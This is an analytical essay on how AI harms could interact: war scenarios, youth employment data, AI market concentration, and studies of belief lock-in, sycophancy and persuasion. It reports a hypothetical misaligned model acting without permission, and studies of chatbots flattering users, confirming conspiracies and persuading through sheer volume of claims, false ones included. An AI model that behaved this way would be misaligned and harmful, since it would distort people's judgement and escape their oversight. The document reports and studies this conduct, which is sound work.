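Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but resistance doesn't always help. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička's branching paths would protect people only if countries that gave up some of AI's benefits to preserve their citizens' influence could withstand competition from countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could.

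### Barak's "hot mess", link by link

Public resistance makes matters worse in the "hot mess" scenario that Barak describes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He has in mind something like the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that no country involved had intended.

The invented scenario begins with heavy job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public opinion turns against the industry, data centre construction slows, and computing power becomes scarce. AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which widens the gap between people who can afford strong AI and people who can't. But scarce computing power could also make AI more expensive and slow the replacement of workers, as Flight argued against Citrini, and that might calm the public.

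A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. Nothing earlier in the scenario causes the attack, so the chain of events depends partly on bad luck. The US government panics and stops developers from releasing new models to the public. It also worries that commercial customers are using computing power it needs, so the earlier shortage makes the restriction more likely. From then on, the best models serve only national security and AI research inside the companies.

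Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, and one or two cases in which a misaligned model acts in the outside world without permission seem to confirm them. China stops sharing its models openly and begins its own secret programme. Each side speeds up because it fears the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the race for the hydrogen bomb. Finally, one side decides that AI and robotics have given it a large but temporary advantage, and it is tempted to strike first. Attacking a nuclear power would be reckless unless the attacker thought it could prevent retaliation. Barak also mentions a danger from the weaker side, because a nuclear power that expected AI defences to make its weapons useless might want to use them while they still worked.

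This scenario links economic disruption to power concentration, and power concentration to war. Moral stagnation plays almost no part because the crisis comes too quickly for it to matter.

Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely take this form, but he does not predict this particular chain, and he thinks things will more likely than not go well. His guess is also less informative than it sounds, because a category that covers both "none of the above" and "all of the above" might well be the most likely bad outcome even if the harms hardly interacted.

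### Long chains and loose models

Barak's chain has roughly seven links: the backlash, the shortage, the attack, the restriction, the secret use, the race and the first strike. If each had a 50 per cent chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of the whole chain would be:

> 0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

But many other chains could also end in disaster. If there were 50 of them, equally long and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would run to the end would be:

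> 1 − (1 − 0.5^7)^50 ≈ 32%

A long chain is therefore a good reason to doubt any one story but a weak reason to dismiss the whole position. But the second figure is no more reliable than the first, because nobody knows how many chains there are and they would not be independent. Many would need the same job losses or the same failure of oversight. If all 50 shared one link, the total would fall only slightly, to about 27 per cent, but breaking that link would stop them all.

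A model that allows so many paths is hard to refute, because it fits both a slump and a boom that leaves people rich but powerless. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that could make their version easier to test, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people still create, and the complexity of new laws. These would show whether people were losing influence in each area. To test whether one loss speeds up another, researchers could compare countries that adopt AI at different rates. If governments in the most automated economies stayed as responsive to their citizens as governments elsewhere, that would be evidence against the theory.

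### Which links to break first

A funder with $10 million still has to choose what to spend it on, however closely the harms are connected. Harms that interact can still be ranked, but the interactions change what the ranking should measure. Suppose that harms X, Y and Z would do 10, 20 and 30 units of damage on their own. X also makes the others worse, adding 30 units when it occurs with Y and 40 when it occurs with Z, while Y and Z don't affect each other. All three together do 130 units.

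| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage it would do alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Damage that remains if someone prevents it | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Damage that prevention avoids | 80 | 50 | 70 |

In these invented figures, X is the mildest harm but the most valuable to prevent. The last row adds up to 200, more than the total damage of 130 units, so nobody can divide that total into a separate share for each harm. In that sense, the harms can't be ranked separately. The funder can still rank ways to address them, and should look for the harm that makes the others worse, provided preventing it is feasible.

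Bales tentatively suggests giving priority to power concentration, which is central to his routes to catastrophe, and to anything that would damage a society's ability to reflect and cooperate. Barak looks for measures that would help in most scenarios, such as more reliable AI, better defences against cyber and biological attacks, and strong AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments. He also wants the economic gains spread widely, since a hot mess becomes much more likely if most people suffer while a few benefit. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours also finds it unclear what anyone could do, although it wants more people to work on the problem.

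Job losses come early in both Barak's scenario and gradual disempowerment, but that is a reason to address them first only if the later harms depend on them. A leader with a loyal automated army could seize power in a country with full employment, and a terrorist attack could lead to secrecy and an arms race without any layoffs. Courts, legislatures and journalists who can see how governments and companies use AI would help in all of these cases. This favours early work on power concentration, even if economic disruption is more likely.

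The same reasoning makes stagnation matter sooner than it does in MacAskill's argument about the distant future. People who have lost the habit of judging arguments for themselves would find it harder to recognise a power grab, agree on how to share the gains from AI, or tell a real emergency from a pretext. A decline in judgement could do serious damage within a few decades, long before anyone could say whether moral progress had stopped.

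## What has happened so far to jobs, markets and the ownership of AI

The American economy in late 2026 does not look like the start of a displacement spiral. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). In October there were 1.09 vacancies for each unemployed person. El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) quotes the White House's chief economist, Kevin Hassett, who put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. Citrini's imaginary memo has unemployment reaching 10.2 per cent only by June 2028, so these figures don't refute it, but they show no sign of the falling demand on which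 the scenario depends.

Low unemployment makes the labour market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November while 178,000 people dropped out of the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The economy now needs at most about 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024, because of retirements and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year, the smallest rise in almost six years.

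In early December 2026, investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates because inflation was above its target and rising. In a displacement spiral, weak spending should instead hold prices down. For now, the boom in AI investment is also creating manual work by lifting hiring in factories, which added 13,000 jobs in November, and in construction, which added 8,000.

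### Fewer openings for young workers

The clearest sign of trouble is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They kept the same firms in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

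ChatGPT came out in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The gap is therefore:

> 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19 per cent

Employment among exposed young workers was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as employment among young people in less exposed work. The figure is not the share of exposed young workers who lost their jobs. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

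Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer beginners. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Employment losses were largest in occupations where people mostly ask the AI model Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Basic pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

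Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, looks at workers aged 22 to 24 in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. After adjusting for other factors, it reports that their employment fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

The drop in hiring began almost at once, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. Only 3.7 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected to use AI later, but few could already have replaced beginners with it.

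### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work may be a better explanation for the early decline. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and managers can supervise them more easily in person. When teams work from home, beginners are harder to train, so firms prefer people who already know the job. Researchers have difficulty separating the effects of AI and remote work because the same occupations are exposed to both. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both kinds of exposure, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom.

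Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When considered separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that chance could explain. They also found similar falls in junior hiring at firms that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

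Other evidence points the same way. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

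Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and then allowed for other differences between them:

| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
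| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data. Education explains about half of it, and the 8 points that remain in the last row could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at knowledge that people learn from books and courses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

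Two further problems make the 19 per cent figure hard to apply to the whole country. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. They have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the earlier gain. The ADP sample also contains few small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey.

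AI and remote work could also have acted together. Deming suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate routine tasks that a computer could read. A firm that already sent a junior analyst written instructions and received a spreadsheet back could send the same instructions to an AI system. This would help explain why the gap was still widening in June 2026, long after offices had adapted to remote work. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the reduction is not yet known.

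### Graduates without a spike in unemployment

Unemployment among new graduates has not jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. They chose the summer because graduates are most likely to be looking for work then, and 2026 because it might be the first year enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

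The unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 who were not in further study was 7.3 per cent. In earlier summers it ranged from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 7.8 per cent in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), an Argentine news report. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. Including them added almost 2 percentage points to the rate, which still did not rise significantly in 2026. Nor did recent graduates do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees.

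Their result is compatible with the payroll study, because someone who trained as a programmer but becomes a restaurant manager reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. That person may earn less and waste years of training, so a steady unemployment rate doesn't rule out harm. The household survey is also small and could miss a modest effect on a narrow group. Fairlie and Wu warn that graduates in 2027 and later could fare worse if firms keep increasing their use of AI.

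For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, most of all for entry-level jobs. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise because firms would need them to supervise AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too. In an experiment within the survey, some managers considered routine junior work and others considered junior work that needed judgement. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actual hiring decisions, but these suggest that beginners' prospects depend heavily on whether firms give them harder tasks.

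Evidence from other countries is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies, which found that job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to those for other occupations after ChatGPT's release. The study did not find a significantly larger fall for junior posts than for senior ones.

### Why the gap is not a displacement spiral

A displacement spiral needs a loss of income large enough to reduce spending across the economy. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57 per cent of the 22–25-year-olds in the ADP sample in November 2022, and that employment then fell by 11 per cent. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample. As a share of all jobs in the sample, the decline was therefore at most:

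> 0.57 × 0.11 × 0.10 ≈ 0.6 per cent

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the same period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate growth because the sample includes only firms that survived, but they are very far from a collapse.

Young workers also earn and spend relatively little. Citrini's scenario depends on well-paid professionals with mortgages. High earners account for a large share of consumer spending, which could fall quickly if firms dismissed many of these professionals. So far, experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs. No study described here finds the next step in the spiral either, in which firms buy AI because their customers have lost wages. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, says that the firms that spend most on AI subscriptions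 are the ones that hire most, according to Infobae. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, because growing firms buy more of everything, but in a spiral one would expect struggling firms to be the keenest buyers.

A fall in hiring could still be followed by dismissals, since firms usually stop recruiting before they dismiss established staff, because it is cheaper and causes less resentment. Hiring fewer beginners now may also leave too few experienced workers in ten years' time. A firm that lets AI do all its junior work may later have nobody able to check that work.

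Early figures could, on the other hand, overstate the net loss of jobs if losses show up before new jobs do, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues. The paper compares jobs since 1978 in existing American businesses with jobs in businesses that entered later. Payroll data from established firms would show the jobs that AI removes but miss many of those that new firms create. New firms would still have to create enough suitable work, and Citrini's argument that AI could do the new jobs too is unresolved.

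### More code, but not much more software

If AI sped up one step of a job but barely changed the finished output, it would threaten fewer jobs than its test scores suggest. Programming is the best place to test this because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

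The first generation of AI coding tools completed a line as the programmer typed, the second wrote code alongside the programmer, and the third worked alone on an assigned task. Developers who used all three made 180 per cent more commits (recorded changes to a program), but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that other people can install).

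Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If code and human work have equal weight, a simplified version of their model is:

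> output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose code and human work both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by 26 per cent. The equal weights are invented, but any weights give a ceiling as long as people do the remaining work. The ceiling no longer applies once AI can also review and approve code reliably.

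Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now has almost no users.

This evidence offers programmers only limited reassurance. An employer who doesn't need more software could use the same tools to produce the old amount with fewer people. The study also leaves out programs that firms write for themselves or sell to other businesses. Citrini's scenario begins in that market, so app store figures can't show whether it has started.

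AI adoption outside programming is spreading from a low base. The Census Bureau changed its question about firms' use of AI in November 2025, so the 2023 figure of 3.7 per cent is not comparable with recent ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, measured with an unchanged question, had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A firm counts as a user whether it runs its whole accounts department on AI or uses it to write an occasional advertisement. JPMorgan's estimate that AI covers 6 per cent of US work hours is therefore a better guide to how much work has changed.

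### Share prices and borrowed money

Investors reacted to the prospect of AI displacing workers long before any displacement could show up in employment figures. When Citrini published its essay in late February 2026, shares fell in several kinds of company the essay described as vulnerable, including payment firms and managers of private credit. Other worries were also pushing the market down at the time. The fall shows that some investors thought the scenario plausible, or expected other people to sell because of it, but it is very weak evidence about whether the scenario is true.

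A bust in AI investment is easier to connect to present conditions. The damage would depend largely on who had lent the money. A company that wastes its own profits hurts its shareholders, while one that can't repay its loans also hurts banks, insurers and pension funds.

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said that the AI boom could end like the dot-com boom of the 1990s but was less likely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not paying for it mainly with debt. The Bank of England was more worried about borrowing. In December 2025 it cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the largest technology companies, much of it as debt. If those estimates are right, Gourinchas's argument that a financial crisis is less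 likely will become weaker each year as borrowing grows.

Higher interest rates also make data centres more expensive to finance. On 4 December 2026 the US government was paying 5.04 per cent to borrow for ten years, and companies normally pay more. Each extra percentage point on a $10 billion loan costs a data centre's owner $100 million a year. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, expects US job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, both because of higher rates and because companies will use AI for work that people used to do. If he is right, it will be hard to tell from the monthly totals whether higher rates or AI caused the slowdown.

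In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial regulators of the major economies, warned that banks and other financial firms could come to depend on a small number of AI suppliers. A fault at one supplier could then disrupt many firms at once. This risk would exist even if AI destroyed no jobs and every data centre made a profit.

### How concentrated the AI industry is

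A few companies own much of what it takes to build advanced AI. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of about 500 AI supercomputers found that companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. About three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States. The survey covered only part of the world's total. Universities are unlikely to have caught up since, because new data centres cost so much.

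Sales are concentrated too. By the figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, three companies handled 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. The total is lowest if the three companies are equally large:

> 3 × (88 ÷ 3)² ≈ 2,580

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. This market would exceed that level even on the most favourable assumption.

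Companies that build the strongest models also know more about them than anyone else. Their staff can use a new model before its release, and outsiders depend on the developer for evidence of what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research. If a developer used its models internally for longer before releasing them, it could gain a large advantage without any change in its share of sales.

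But a concentrated market can still be competitive. When Epoch AI's staff tested leading models on their own work in October 2026, the best two came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study used tools from both companies and from GitHub. A customer who can switch suppliers within days is much harder to exploit than one who depends on a single railway or power company.

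Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a further check. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models on average. With a lag that short, a university or newspaper could examine official claims using a system almost as good as the government's. But the estimate is more than a year old, and a lag of months could matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Running a model also takes chips, so a newspaper could run only a few copies, while the owner of a large data centre could run a great many.

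On balance, the evidence shows that very few companies lead the AI industry and that none is clearly ahead of the others. This gives some protection against one company taking power alone, but much less against several companies working together.

### Economic concentration and political power

Governments can overrule companies and their founders even when market dominance or wealth gives them influence. Standard Oil once controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining, yet the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

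Political power can also become concentrated while the AI market remains competitive, since a government can buy surveillance tools from whichever company bids lowest. This would not be visible in market shares, so better evidence would be what happened when a judge, an official or a newspaper tried to stop the government.

In November 2026, American voters frustrated partly by the cost of living took Congress from the ruling party and gave the Democrats full control, the Los Angeles Times reports. This supports Barak's argument that people in economic pain would punish their government. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in the future he fears, because the government that lost these elections still depended on millions of human officials, soldiers and taxpayers.

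The number of officials governments replace with AI would be a better early warning of that future than AI companies' financial accounts.

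## Whether AI use already narrows belief and weakens judgement

Payroll records and market shares don't show whether a society is stagnating, and no agency publishes figures on whether it is still learning from its moral mistakes. Researchers can test smaller claims that the philosophical argument about stagnation relies on, such as that people who use the same AI come to think alike, or that they lose skills they no longer practise. Most of this research covers minutes or months of AI use, but moral change can take decades, as the abolition of slavery did.

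### How a false belief could lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and AI could lead each other into a false belief without anybody lying. Developers train AI models on what people write and prefer. People adopt some of what the models tell them, and the next model learns from those people. People can then hear their own opinion from a model and mistake it for independent confirmation.

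In their mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how harmful a chemical is. Each person keeps making observations, which contain random errors, and reports an overall belief to a single AI. The AI pools the reports and tells everyone the result. People treat its answer as new evidence although it already includes their own, so they count the same observation twice, report the result to the AI, and later count it again. After one round trip through the AI and back, the weight of an observation has changed by a factor of:

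> (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

N − 1 is the number of users, since N includes the AI. λ₁ measures how far the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ how far each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means giving the other's belief its full stated weight, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight.

Suppose an AI has 100 users, and trust between each user and the AI is 0.09 in both directions. An observation comes back to each user with 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081 of its original weight. All 100 users then report it to the AI again, which makes 0.81 in total. The echo is multiplied by this factor on every round trip, so it shrinks and beliefs converge on the truth. If trust is 0.11 in both directions, the factor is 1.21 and the echo grows. After 20 round trips, the echo of an early observation has 1.5 per cent of its original weight in the first case and 45 times its original weight in the second. New observations accumulate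 too slowly to outweigh an echo that grows exponentially, so everyone becomes certain of whatever the first few observations happened to suggest. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the factor exceeds 1.

That threshold looks easy to cross. With a million users, trust only slightly above 0.001 in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, so that together they counted as one person, lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The danger therefore depends on whether the AI counts 100 people repeating its own answer as 100 independent sources. The model also assumes that the AI's only evidence is what users report. Real systems have other sources, and people sometimes check facts, but it is unclear how much this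 would weaken the loop.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also models an AI that learns from beliefs it has influenced. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve what people learn across a wide range of conditions, but only if the AI doesn't update too quickly. In the same model, replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one subject.

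### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation to see what the loop might look like in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 artificial people, whose starting opinions came from Reddit and covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" read and summarised all their opinions, and they consulted it before revising their own. On every topic, opinions started spread out and ended bunched near one extreme of the scale. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring, and the average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

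This is weak evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and the same model played both roles. Real people also learn things from their jobs, relatives and newspapers that can contradict a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over one year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They measured diversity by the size of the smallest branch that contained both concepts in a pair. Scores run from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, a pair whose smallest shared branch holds 1,000 would score 0.5. The main tests covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality,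 politics or religion.

The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users, but it rose among GPT-3.5 users, contrary to the hypothesis. The results were more consistent when OpenAI replaced one version of a model with another trained on newer data. Diversity turned downwards at all three replacements the researchers could test. A sudden change in trend is better evidence than a slow decline, because most other influences on users change gradually.

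But the mix of users might also have changed, because curious people may try a new version first and then leave. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually. Diversity fell after version changes on all six of their measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07). They call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why diversity fell.

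A more basic problem with using WildChat to study belief is that it records what people asked about, not what they thought. A student who stops asking about religion and starts asking only about tax law asks about fewer topics but may have the same faith. The conversations were also with models that are now obsolete, and people use their successors for very different tasks.

### More similar essays, more moderate opinions

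Experiments on writing show a loss of variety more directly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT produced more similar essays and were worse at recalling their own arguments. Qiu and colleagues cite other studies in which language models reduced the variety of a group's writing or ideas.

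AI use can narrow the range of ideas even if it improves every individual's work. Suppose 20 people write stories alone and come up with 15 different plots, some of them dull. If they all ask the same chatbot, which tends to suggest the same five good plots, the average story may get better while the number of plots falls to five. Nobody notices the loss, because each writer sees only one story. Losing unusual opinions in the same way could matter more for moral progress than improving the average one, since opposition to slavery was once an eccentric opinion.

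However, more similar essays don't prove that people's convictions have become more similar. Someone may use a chatbot's standard phrases in a school assignment and still disagree with them. A loss of variety can also be an improvement if some of the lost opinions are false. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was about a fifth smaller among those who had talked to an ordinary chatbot than among those who had not. A chatbot designed to agree more with its users had no clear effect on the gap.

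This shift could ease political hatred, but it is also a small step towards uniformity, which matters for lock-in. To judge whether it is good or bad, researchers would need to know whether people moved because they had heard better reasons or because the chatbot favoured the middle.

### Flattery and moral judgement

A chatbot that agrees with everybody could make people harder to persuade, though it would not make them think alike. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by AI "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong,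 the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were at fault. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how ratings differed between flattering and critical replies, on seven-point scales.

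| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but their sense of being in the right still rose by about 25 per cent and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10 per cent. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference. In an earlier version of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may explain the effects.

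The experiments compared flattering AI with critical AI and had no group without AI, so they can't show whether an ordinary user judges quarrels worse than someone who talks to nobody, or to a loyal friend who would also take their side. The results could equally mean that an honest chatbot makes people more willing to apologise. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, right after the conversation.

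People may find it hard to protect themselves from flattery because they like it and often fail to notice it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners solved problems with chatbots that flattered them a lot or a little, and most did not notice how flattery affected the answers. When the less flattering chatbot disagreed with one user's mistaken theory about what was wrong with a model, the user kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Users did say that the less flattering chatbot offered more alternative ideas.

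*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that its 53 participants found an "immoral" chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. The paper infers from this that they were unaware of the chatbot's influence, but people can like a speaker and still notice an attempt to influence them.

### What people delegate to chatbots

Experiments show how AI can affect judgement, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI system sorted the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages. It looked for cases where Claude might distort users' view of reality, make moral judgements for them, or make decisions that should reflect their own values.

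Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In many of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or a divine mission. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality.

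The researchers found signs of actual harm as well as risk. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude, then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted moral judgement, the harm closest to moral stagnation. But their method could detect a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people who gradually absorb somebody else's values seldom do that.

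The figures for risk also depend on a classifier whose accuracy is hard to assess. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe". Anthropic was studying its own product, though the results are not flattering.

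In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the increase might reflect a change in who sends ratings. Users rated conversations with these risks more favourably than average, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer flattery. If developers train models on such ratings, they may unintentionally reward the behaviour that weakens users' judgement.

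### Persuasion that mostly fades

Chatbots can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The humans included ordinary internet users, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters.

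The AI won mainly because it wrote more. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

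This result is worrying because, if AI persuades through the number of claims it makes, better arguments may not win. AI could spread cruel views as easily as compassionate ones, and people who receive 37 claims in 15 minutes have little time to consider any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could gain power, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. Even if everyone had equal access to AI, society could then drift towards the opinions of a few companies.

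But the effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining human effect could be due to chance. A chatbot also raised more than three times as much for a children's charity as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

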